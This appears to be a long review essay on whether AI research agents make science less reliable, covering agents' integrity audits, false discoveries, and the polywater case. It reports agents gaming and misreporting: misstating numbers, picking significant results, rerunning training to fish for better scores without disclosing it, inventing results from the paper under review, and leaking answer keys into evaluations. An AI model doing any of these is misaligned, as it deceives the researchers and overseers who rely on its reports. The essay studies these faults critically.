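The nine agents performed very differently on the integrity check. The last column of this table gives the share of each agent's numbers that the provenance checker certified, averaged over the papers the checker could process.

| Agent | Papers that passed (of 15) | Integrity criteria met (%) | Numbers certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98 | 76 |
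| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 65 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54 | 17 |

Language models misreport their own work at different rates, which suggests that the fault is not inherent in the technology. Claude Opus 5 met 60 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90 percent, so a single update can make a large difference. Extra time does not explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra had the shortest typical run, at 1.3 hours, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest, at 19.5 hours.

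Progress has not been steady, though, as Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Models from different companies also ran in different software scaffolds, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program for checking completed work more often failed to run for some of the Claude agents, so some of the differences in results may come from the scaffolds.

The certified shares are also hard to compare across agents. Claude Opus 5.5 met nearly as many criteria as the best agents, but the checker certified only 14 percent of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked mainly at headline results, which Claude Opus 5.5 reported correctly, and that many of its other numbers are harder to trace. They argue that the checker works equally well for all agents, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's score. The checker certified 76 percent of GPT-6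 Astra's numbers. If 92 percent of those certifications were right, it recognized roughly 70 percent of the numbers, about twice its average. The high score may partly reflect files that were easier to search, which are useful but do not make a result more likely to be true. It also comes from only four papers.

Agents that keep better records may not be more willing to accept surprising evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 described its own work far more accurately than its predecessor did, but it followed reversed evidence less often than the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that knows more can answer more questions without looking at the data, so this problem could grow as models improve. GPT-6 Astra keeps the best records, but nobody has published a test of it on the edited files, which would help show whether it also follows surprising evidence.

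### No matched comparison with people

None of these studies gave human scientists the same tasks and graded them the same way. Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents do not adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they compared the agents only with one another. Many biologists given the file with PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped would probably also answer PECAM1. They might be more likely than the agents to complain about the file, so a comparison would have to measure complaints as well as answers.

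Papers written by people also contain plenty of reporting errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which a program recalculated about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. This result is not comparable with the 114 failures, because the program checked only whether the numbers in a paper agreed with one another, not whether they matched the original data. A fair comparison would apply the same 18 or so criteria to research projects by people, including all their code, logs and discarded runs. Few researchers keep records complete enough for this, and some honest papers would certainly fail.

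Without such a comparison, the studies cannot show whether handing a project to an agent makes its conclusions less reliable. Their results matter even if people do no better, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in far more papers than a person could write.

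## Does cheap analysis produce more false discoveries?

Agents can finish in minutes an analysis that would take a person days or weeks, and some researchers expect this to fill the literature with false discoveries. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, warn that agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. Step by step, the argument runs:

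1. Agents make analyses cheap, so researchers run many more of them.
2. More analyses yield more striking artifacts.
3. Researchers and agents select the striking results for reporting.
4. Checking does not keep pace.
5. So a larger share of reported discoveries is false.

Analyses now take little effort to run, and researchers are taking advantage of this. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 39 percent of economists regularly used coding agents. More analyses will produce more artifacts, but also more true findings, so the share of false findings will rise only if something else changes too.

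### Why volume is not enough

Suppose researchers test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 percent are true. Their tests detect 80 percent of the true effects, and artifacts mimic an effect in 5 percent of the tests of false hypotheses. The researchers get 80 true findings from the 100 true hypotheses and 495 false findings from the 9,900 false ones, so only 14 percent of their 575 findings are true.

Now suppose that checking every finding removes 90 percent of the artifacts but also 5 percent of the true effects. This leaves 76 true findings and about 50 false ones, so 61 percent are true.

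In general, if a share t of the hypotheses is true, the tests detect a share d of true effects, and artifacts mimic an effect in a share a of the other cases, then before any check

share of findings that are true = td / [td + (1 − t)a]

The number of hypotheses does not appear in the formula. If agents test ten times as many, they get ten times as many false findings and ten times as many true ones. The literature would be no less reliable than before, but the extra false findings could still do harm, for example if doctors act on them.

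| Scenario | True findings | False findings | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, no check | 80 | 495 | 14 |
| Ten times as many hypotheses | 800 | 4,950 | 14 |
| Only 0.1 percent of hypotheses true | 8 | 500 | 1.6 |
| Best of five analyses for each hypothesis | 100 | 2,240 | 4.3 |
| Original example, every finding checked | 76 | 50 | 61 |
| Ten times as many hypotheses, same number of checks | 796 | 4,505 | 15 |

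The share of findings that are true falls if researchers test hypotheses that are less likely to be true, or if they try several analyses and report the best. With five independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a false effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real increase would be smaller.

In the last row, the researchers have 5,750 findings but can still check only 575. They remove false findings from that tenth as effectively as before and leave the rest unchecked, so the share of findings that are true falls from 61 to 15 percent. More findings can therefore make a literature less reliable, but only if its reliability had depended on checks that do not increase with the number of findings.

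### Whether the hypotheses get worse

NHANES, a large American health survey, is a good place to look because anyone can download its data and analyze them with standard software. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

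The 341 papers named 169 factors and 138 conditions, which make about 23,000 possible pairs of a factor and a condition. If none of these pairs were really linked, testing them all would still produce more than 1,100 results with a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who starts from the data and writes up whatever is significant is testing hypotheses that are very unlikely to be true.

Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers. Suchak and colleagues corrected the p-values for the number of hypotheses, and only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant. Serum vitamin D was among those that did not. Its p-value of 0.032 was the 23rd smallest, and the correction (the Benjamini–Yekutieli method) gives

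0.032 × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28) / 23 ≈ 0.153

This method is strict. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which leaves out the sum in parentheses (about 3.9), would have kept all 28 associations. But the 28 come only from papers that reported an association. Nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested without finding one, and including those would make either correction stricter. So the exact number of false associations is uncertain, but it would be surprising if there were only a few.

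Some of the growth comes from papers that test the same hypotheses again. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that covered the same factor and outcome as another paper. There were 12 of these in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Because the papers use the same survey, they share its systematic errors, and a second paper adds little evidence to the first.

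Neither study shows that AI caused the increase. Suchak and colleagues suspect paper mills (organizations that sell manuscripts), and their data end before research agents were in wide use. The NHANES case does show that people will use easy analysis to comb through a dataset when journals accept the results.

Agents may not have worse ideas than people. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. There is also some evidence from biology. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz chose two existing drugs to test against liver fibrosis and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs worked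 on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is a very small sample, and a company naturally picks examples that went well.

But Sherburn's models did not choose their own problems, which is the stage where the NHANES papers went wrong. Agents seem weaker at choosing problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists poor judgment about what is worth publishing among agents' recurring faults.

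Agents may also propose hypotheses that are too similar. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of natural science and got similar answers. They attribute this to training that rewards answers people find familiar. As a result, many groups may test the same false hypothesis. If 20 groups each test it on their own data, with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will get a false positive it could publish. Still, familiar hypotheses may well be true more often than daring ones, so this similarity need not lower the share of findings that are true.

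### Whether agents select striking results

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the NHANES data for 2017 and 2018. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. The agents could decide whom to include, which other factors to adjust for, and how to define the outcome, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices. Each agent got the result it was told to find.

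The outcome was a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. These are the estimated changes in the score for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter of blood, with the second agent's figures converted to the same units:

| Instruction | Change in score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no correlation | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

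The two estimates don't really conflict, although the agents reached opposite conclusions. The second interval is more than twice as wide as the first and includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small effect, which a careful reader could have noticed. The experiment still shows how easily an agent can produce either conclusion, but not what agents do when nobody tells them the answer.

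#### Asking for a compelling finding

Gunsilius and colleagues tested this with a less specific request. They simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants, measuring nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The program had no effect on any of them. They let agents explore the data and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding." A single test chosen in advance would be significant about 5 percent of the time.

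| Model | Runs with a significant finding (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54 |

There were 18 combinations of outcome and date. If these were independent, testing each once and reporting the best would give a significant result 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). To reach 98 percent, GPT-6-Luna must have tried more analyses, for example with subgroups or different sets of control variables.

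These false findings were chance fluctuations that the agents had selected, not instrument errors. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on fresh simulated data with no effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time. The code was fine, and the false findings arose because the agents had used the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

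Simulated data might make the model behave unusually, so the researchers also used real data from three published economics experiments. They either shuffled the treatment labels among the participants or invented a treatment that nobody had received, so that the assigned treatment could have no effect. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102 runs, including all 34 that used data from a workplace wellness program.

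In another setting, the agents received a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger had published in 1994. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", but Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with one, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." It recognized the study in about a fifth of its runs, but it behaved in almost the same way after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. Its good behavior here is weak evidence of how it will behave on other datasets, because it also reported false findings in 74 percent of the simulated trials.

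Openly telling an agent which view to take may be less of a problem than it used to be. When Gunsilius and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to take an anti-immigration view, 13 of 18 agents reported that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare. With a pro-immigration view, 9 of 19 reported a significant increase. No agent running on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. A polite request for something compelling influenced GPT-6-Luna much more than an assigned ideology did.

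The bias can also appear only in the wording. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two coding agents analyze immigration and support for social policy 20 times each. Biased prompts affected how the agents described their results rather than the estimates, so a check that compared only the numbers would have missed the bias.

#### Fishing for a better score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that selected results without being asked for anything compelling, although their task was to beat a baseline. In this test, called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU hours. The baseline was a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen.

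GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both reported larger gains because they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point from run to run, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 points above the method's mean.

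In their records, the agents recognized what the reruns would do. Claude Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's results, which removes part of the benefit of using one. The test so far covers only one human method, so its 15 percent figure is little evidence about AI research in general, but these reruns are a clear example of the selection on which the argument depends.

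### Whether checking keeps pace

In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, which was typically more than 300. But they always returned an uncorrected p-value as their main result, and they gave the corrected value in the opening of the report at most a quarter of the time.

The corrections were also unreliable. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Other runs on samples of the same data counted from 6 to 194 analyses, so whether a finding stayed significant depended on how much the agent explored. If an agent stops at its first significant result, this method corrects only for the few tests it has run, even though it would have run more if that result had not been significant.

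Besides the number of papers, outside checks may weaken because editors find it harder to tell which papers deserve a thorough review. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal editor who has to make that choice without seeing how good each researcher is. An ambitious project is a useful sign of a good researcher when weaker researchers find it hard to imitate one. As research gets easier to produce, more of them can. The editor then directs more scrutiny to weak papers, and reviewers volunteer less time because they expect to contribute less to science.

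In this model, making research easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge past some threshold and may reduce it, even if the editor follows the best possible policy. The reduction would never occur if the editor could observe quality directly. The model does not predict what share of published findings will be false or show how close real journals are to the threshold. Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is real. Achim cites a study in which manuscripts written with AI were less likely to be published when their writing was more sophisticated, while the opposite held for manuscripts written without AI. Reviewers were also accepting a shrinking share of invitations before agents became common.

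### Cheap refutation

The most serious objection to the argument is that agents also make findings easier to refute. After one agent has tried hundreds of analyses to find a striking result, another can try hundreds more to refute it. In the example, if a check wrongly rejects 5 percent of true effects, it has to reject only about 85 percent of the artifacts for most of the remaining findings to be true.

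Several tools of this kind exist. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, whose agents design a series of tests that a hypothesis should fail if it is false, then combine the results in a way that limits false positives. POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code got 93 percent of its reproduction tasks right and OpenAI's Codex got 62 percent.

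Gunsilius and colleagues offer a check for selection that would be impractical with human analysts, because it restarts the agent hundreds of times with no memory of what it did before:

1. Keep the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis, and its p-value, p.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the program on each.
3. Separate the samples in which the program gives a p-value of p or less from those in which it gives a larger one.
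4. Restart the agent on samples from both groups, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

If the agent makes the same choice in a share f of the favorable samples and a share u of the unfavorable ones, the corrected p-value is

pf / [pf + (1 − p)u]

When f and u are equal, this equals p, because the result did not influence the choice of analysis. On the restaurant data, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.025. It chose the same analysis in 12.6 percent of the favorable samples and 7.2 percent of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043.

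In the simulated trials, this test reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98 percent to 5.1 percent. But when the program did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the test detected an effect only 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for a test of employment chosen in advance. The test corrects only for selection. A faulty instrument would distort the small samples in the same way as the full dataset, so an artifact could pass.

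Fa and Culjak accept that refutation now takes little effort, and they want agents to attempt it for every claim based on existing data. But they argue that only new measurements can settle an empirical claim. Reanalyzing the same data may only add plausible explanations, whereas an experiment can rule some out. POPPER, for instance, uses only existing databases, and its developers describe a case in which it could wrongly accept that a gene plays a role in a type of immune cell.

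This answer is right that reanalysis cannot confirm a discovery, since it cannot separate a real effect from a constant systematic error. But it understates how many false claims reanalysis can refute when the evidence against them is already in the files. The critics of the cancer microbiome study and of the A-Lab, for example, worked entirely from existing data.

Someone also has to want to refute the result. When the prompts in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* nudged agents toward confirming a result, the agents became worse at flagging tasks with missing data or code. Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell from 100 to 70 percent, and Codex's fell from 90 to 60 percent. An author who asks an agent to check a paper before submission may unintentionally nudge it in the same way.

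### How soon a false claim meets a hard test

Because reanalysis has limits, the argument applies much more to some fields than to others. Bisht and colleagues compare fields by how quickly and completely a researcher finds out that an idea was wrong.

| Field | Hard test | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks each step of the proof | Seconds |
| Software | The program runs and passes its tests | Seconds to hours |
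| Materials science | A laboratory makes the material and identifies it | Up to months |
| Laboratory biology | An experiment on cells or animals | Weeks to years |
| Observational medicine | A randomized trial | Years, or it never happens |

In software, an agent can write a thousand faulty programs and do little harm, because good tests will reject them before anyone sees them. This is why Fa and Culjak think the success of coding agents is a poor guide to how agents will do in biology. Software tests are sometimes bad, as Sakana's useless kernels showed, but outsiders can find that out quickly.

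Materials science is in between. A computer simulation can estimate in hours whether a compound is stable, but Bisht and colleagues point out that this estimate is only a proxy. A chemist still has to make the compound, and the result needs interpretation before it counts as evidence.

In laboratory biology, testing a hypothesis takes far longer than proposing one. According to Google DeepMind, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, Co-Scientist, which had no access to their unpublished result, ranked the same explanation first among its five suggestions. The suggestion was right. If it had been wrong, it might have taken years of experiments to show that, and an agent could have produced hundreds more suggestions in the meantime.

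The argument is most convincing in observational medicine, where the data are public, an analysis costs almost nothing, and there are thousands of associations to test. A false association may never be tested rigorously, because few links between a blood marker and a disease are important enough for anyone to pay for a trial. The NHANES papers suggest that the number of false findings was already growing before agents could carry out a whole study.

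Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary because they think agents will eventually run automated laboratories and test their own hypotheses. Google DeepMind is more cautious, noting that such laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and cannot make cells grow faster. They also would not help much with NHANES, since a robot cannot run a clinical trial. New measurements don't help if their analysis is weak, as it was at the A-Lab.

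## When agreement, review or replication counts as confirmation

When a rigorous test would take years, or nobody will pay for one, people tend to judge a claim by whether others agree with it. Agreement can mean that other laboratories get the same result, referees find no fault, or someone reruns the code and gets the same number. This agreement is weaker evidence if everyone who agrees could have made the same mistake.

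### Three laboratories and one shared cause

If three laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of mistaking an artifact for a real effect, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three make the mistake is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that half of each laboratory's risk comes from one shared cause, such as an impure chemical from the same supplier. The chemical is impure 10 percent of the time, and all three laboratories then go wrong together. When it is pure, each still has an 11.1 percent chance of going wrong on its own, which keeps its total risk at 20 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111). The probability that all three are wrong is now

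0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10 percent. An impurity of this kind is a shared error, a fault common to several studies or reviewers that makes them agree on something false. Each laboratory is exactly as reliable as before, so nobody could detect the problem by looking at their individual error rates.

| Laboratories that agree | All wrong if errors are independent (%) | All wrong if half the risk is shared (%) |
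|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 10.0 |

If every laboratory would detect a real effect, one positive report multiplies the odds in its favor by 1/0.2, or 5. Three independent reports multiply them by 125, but three reports with the shared cause multiply them by only about 10. A hundred more laboratories using the same chemical would hardly raise that figure. Adding one laboratory with a different supplier and its own 20 percent risk would reduce the chance that they all report a false positive from 10 to 2 percent. OPERA's short-pulse repeat likewise did little to support its claim of faster-than-light neutrinos, because it used the original timing chain.

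### Polywater

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a researcher in Kostroma, Russia, let water vapor condense in hair-thin glass tubes. After a few weeks the liquid had separated into two parts, and the lower one was denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed an institute of physical chemistry in Moscow, took up the work. His team found that the liquid was thick, froze at about −40 degrees Celsius and boiled at about 200. Deryagin came to believe it was a new and more stable form of water.

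Good laboratories confirmed Deryagin's findings. The Distillations magazine article *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) describes how Brian Pethica's group at Unilever in England followed his directions and got the same liquid. The group wondered whether silicates were leaching out of the glass, but doubted it because Deryagin had used quartz. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopy expert at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues published an infrared spectrum of the liquid that matched no known substance. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, they had compared it with 100,000 other spectra. They also found slight contamination but considered it too small to matter. They proposed that the water molecules had joined into a network, or polymer, and named the liquid polywater.

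Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater from 1962 to 1974, including 132 in 1970. The count covers the whole debate, so many of the publications are not confirmations.

The laboratories that did confirm polywater used the same recipe. They put freshly drawn tubes in air almost saturated with water, waited a few days for liquid to condense, and let the ordinary water evaporate, which left a tiny amount of residue. They measured its density, viscosity, freezing point and spectrum with different instruments, but if the residue was dirt, all the instruments would correctly show that it was not ordinary water.

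#### The chemical analyses

Deryagin gave 25 samples to another Soviet chemist, V. L. Talrose, for analysis. Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, recounts that Talrose found fatty substances in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater. Deryagin replied that only those 25 samples were contaminated.

Rousseau was one of the chemists who helped end the polywater affair. When he and Sergio Porto aimed a laser at some polywater to record its spectrum, the sample turned into black char, which suggested that it contained carbon. Later, at Bell Laboratories, he and the analytical chemists there found that samples were up to 60 percent sodium, 15 percent chlorine and 15 percent sulfate. Supporters accepted that his samples were contaminated but said theirs were not. Like the believers in N-rays, they could treat any negative result as a failure to make real polywater.

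Rousseau therefore tested the spectrum, which was the best evidence for polywater. He made some from heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have twice the usual mass. Two atoms joined by a bond of stiffness k vibrate at a frequency of

ν = (1/2π)√(k/μ), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

The reduced mass μ is 0.94 for oxygen (mass 16) and ordinary hydrogen (mass 1), and 1.78 for oxygen and heavy hydrogen (mass 2). If the spectrum came from bonds between hydrogen and oxygen, switching to heavy hydrogen should have lowered its frequencies to about √(0.94/1.78), or 73 percent, of their former values. They did not change, so something other than water was absorbing the light.

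In June 1970 he played a game of handball, wrung out his T-shirt and recorded the spectrum of his sweat. It looked strikingly like polywater's. This result was harder for supporters to dismiss because it did not depend on whose samples were clean. If a common contaminant could produce almost the same spectrum Lippincott had published, that spectrum was no longer good evidence for a new kind of water.

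In Time's *Doubts about Polywater*, Robert Davis, a chemist at Purdue University, explains how sweat got into so many careful laboratories. People give off organic salts from their skin and lungs, and porous glass can absorb them. Davis added that attempts to make polywater in polyethylene tubes, which are not porous, had always failed. This fits contamination, but Lippincott's group thought the quartz surface made the water polymerize, so they would also have expected polyethylene to fail. The tests with heavy water and sweat better distinguished the two explanations. Every laboratory had people in it, so confirming the result in another country did not remove the source of contamination.

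At a conference in 1970, Lippincott said that his laboratory had a problem with impurities and that he had struggled to repeat his earlier results. In *The physical properties of anomalous water* (1971), Mansfield found that liquid made by Deryagin's method behaved much like an ordinary solution as the humidity changed. By the time Physics Today published *Anomalous water* (1973), Deryagin had agreed with his opponents that impurities caused the effect.

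Rousseau recalls that nearly all polywater research stopped once he published the sweat result in January 1971. Ackermann's figures suggest that it ended more slowly, with 129 publications that year and 56 the next, though some of these presumably reported older work or analyzed the impurities.

### Reproduction and replication

The laboratories that confirmed polywater made new samples, so they were attempting replications. Checks on computational research are often only reproductions, in which someone reruns the original code on the original data. This repeats any artifact in the original result. If a script counts refused requests as wrong answers, every rerun will show the same false drop in accuracy.

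Reproduction can reveal that someone invented a number, copied it from the wrong file or left a step out of the paper. It tests whether the code produces the reported result, but not whether the result is true.

People who describe their own systems can blur this difference. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent from Google that beat the best human results on 86 of 107 problems in AI. Their audit reran the code behind each paper, looked for violations of the task's rules, checked that the references existed and compared the written method with the program. Most human papers are checked less thoroughly than this. But Nam, Yoon and colleagues call the results "fully verified and reproducible", and the audit supports only "reproducible". Verifying that the methods are better would also require testing them on new data, preferably with evaluation code that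 the agent had not used.

### Agents that could see the answer

Even a reproduction is weaker evidence if the checker knows which number to expect. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. The researchers had run the code for 211 of the tasks three times and got identical results. The other ten tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced from those files.

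Each agent attempted every task three times, in three conditions. It first had only the data and code. It then also had the published paper. In the last condition it had the paper and a prompt that told it to try other defensible analyses and choose results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". These are the scores on the ten impossible tasks:

| What the agent had | Claude Code correct (%) | Codex correct (%) |
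|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100 | 100 |
| Data, code and paper | 63 | 90 |
| Data, code, paper and confirming prompt | 70 | 60 |

The study attributes a fall of 30 percentage points in each agent's score to the prompt, but it measures Claude Code's fall from its score without the paper and Codex's from its score with the paper. Claude Code's score had already fallen to 63 percent when it got the paper, and the prompt did not lower it further. The paper lowered Codex's score only slightly, and the prompt lowered it much more. With only 30 attempts in each cell, the difference between 63 and 70 percent is two answers.

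When the agents failed at the task in the prompt, they filled the gaps with plausible results based on numbers in the paper. Because these results came from the paper, their agreement with it was worthless as a check.

A journal that looked only at overall accuracy would probably choose the confirming prompt. Codex got 74 percent of all 221 tasks right with it, compared with 65 percent with the paper and an ordinary prompt. It gave up on broken code much less often, and the impossible tasks were too few to affect the total much. It would be safer to withhold the paper's results until the agent has reported its own.

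The researchers also tested the agents on 28 social-science papers from an older benchmark. Both agents got every task right when the files included the paper's title and authors. Without these, Claude Code scored 88.9 percent and Codex 76.5 percent, so the agents may have gotten some answers right by recognizing the paper. But removing the title and authors may also have made some files harder to use, since Codex gave no answer on 16.7 percent of the tasks.

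An author's description of the work can have a similar influence. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), an agent audited papers using checklists that their authors had filled in. The agent requested clarification or repairs less often with completed checklists than with blank ones for 13 of 39 results, and equally often for 23. Some completed checklists presumably answered real questions, and one helped expose a problem because the author had promised a script that was missing. But the researchers warn that a checklist can also lead an agent to overlook a fault.

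### What a reviewer can find in the paper alone

Luo and colleagues tested whether reviewers can detect faults without seeing how an agent did its work. They studied two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, using an invented puzzle about strings of colored shapes that was unlikely to have appeared in either system's training data.

Both systems produce several candidate studies and choose one to develop or report. They should choose using training and validation scores, because the test data are for measuring the chosen method afterwards. Luo and colleagues took groups of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. This should not have affected the choice, but The AI Scientist chose that candidate in 31.5 percent of trials, down from 82 percent before the reversal.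 It chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49 percent, up from zero. It was selecting for good test scores, which makes the reported score too high, and a reader of the finished paper would see only the chosen candidate.

They then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for this fault and three others. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

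| Fault | Correct from paper alone (%) | Correct from paper, logs and code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Post hoc selection | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| All four | 51.4 | 74.0 |

Given only the paper, the model flagged 47 percent of the faulty projects and 44 percent of the sound ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 78 percent of the faulty projects and 30 percent of the sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten were faulty, only about 22 percent of the flags would be correct, and the rest would be false alarms that someone still had to investigate.

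The comparison may exaggerate how much the logs and code help reviewers find some faults. The systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics, so Luo and colleagues planted these faults in the code and changed the logs to match. If they left the papers unchanged, a reviewer with only the paper could not have found the planted faults. But the logs and code also helped with poor benchmark choices and post hoc selection, which the systems committed on their own. Luo and colleagues sensibly recommend that journals require logs and code for papers by research agents.

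### Referees in the 936-agent study

The study by Ahmad and colleagues that produced the graph of rate-limit errors also tested review by agents. According to Maier, it began in one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People provided hardware, budgets and topics, and were supposed to leave the code and papers alone. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, and linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Most of the language models the agents studied were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so checking results by running the code was practical.

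When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is better than expected given the many misreported numbers in *Into the Unknown*, perhaps because of the links to the files. But the graph of rate-limit errors would presumably have passed this check too, because the errors were in the files.

In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Reviews this cheap are attractive because people take so long to check work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

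#### Reading the text

Some of the journal's referees read only the text of a paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Sixteen drafts are too few to rule out a moderate ability to distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones, but a referee who objects either way gives authors no reason to disclose a weakness.

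According to Maier, 21 configurations of text-only judges also failed a simple test with scrambled text. The test is a useful negative control because a paper whose words are in random order has no argument to assess.

These weaknesses also cast doubt on one of the study's main results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. In a blind comparison of 202 agent papers with similar human ones, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigor on a ten-point scale. But the raters were two Gemini models that saw only the text, so they could judge how rigorous a paper sounded but not whether its code did what the paper claimed. The overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. Papers from the other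 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

#### Running the code

The referees stopped when their computing credit ran out, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program was supposed to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key. Another gave a model the functions it was meant to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor warned the other agents, one of them checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant.

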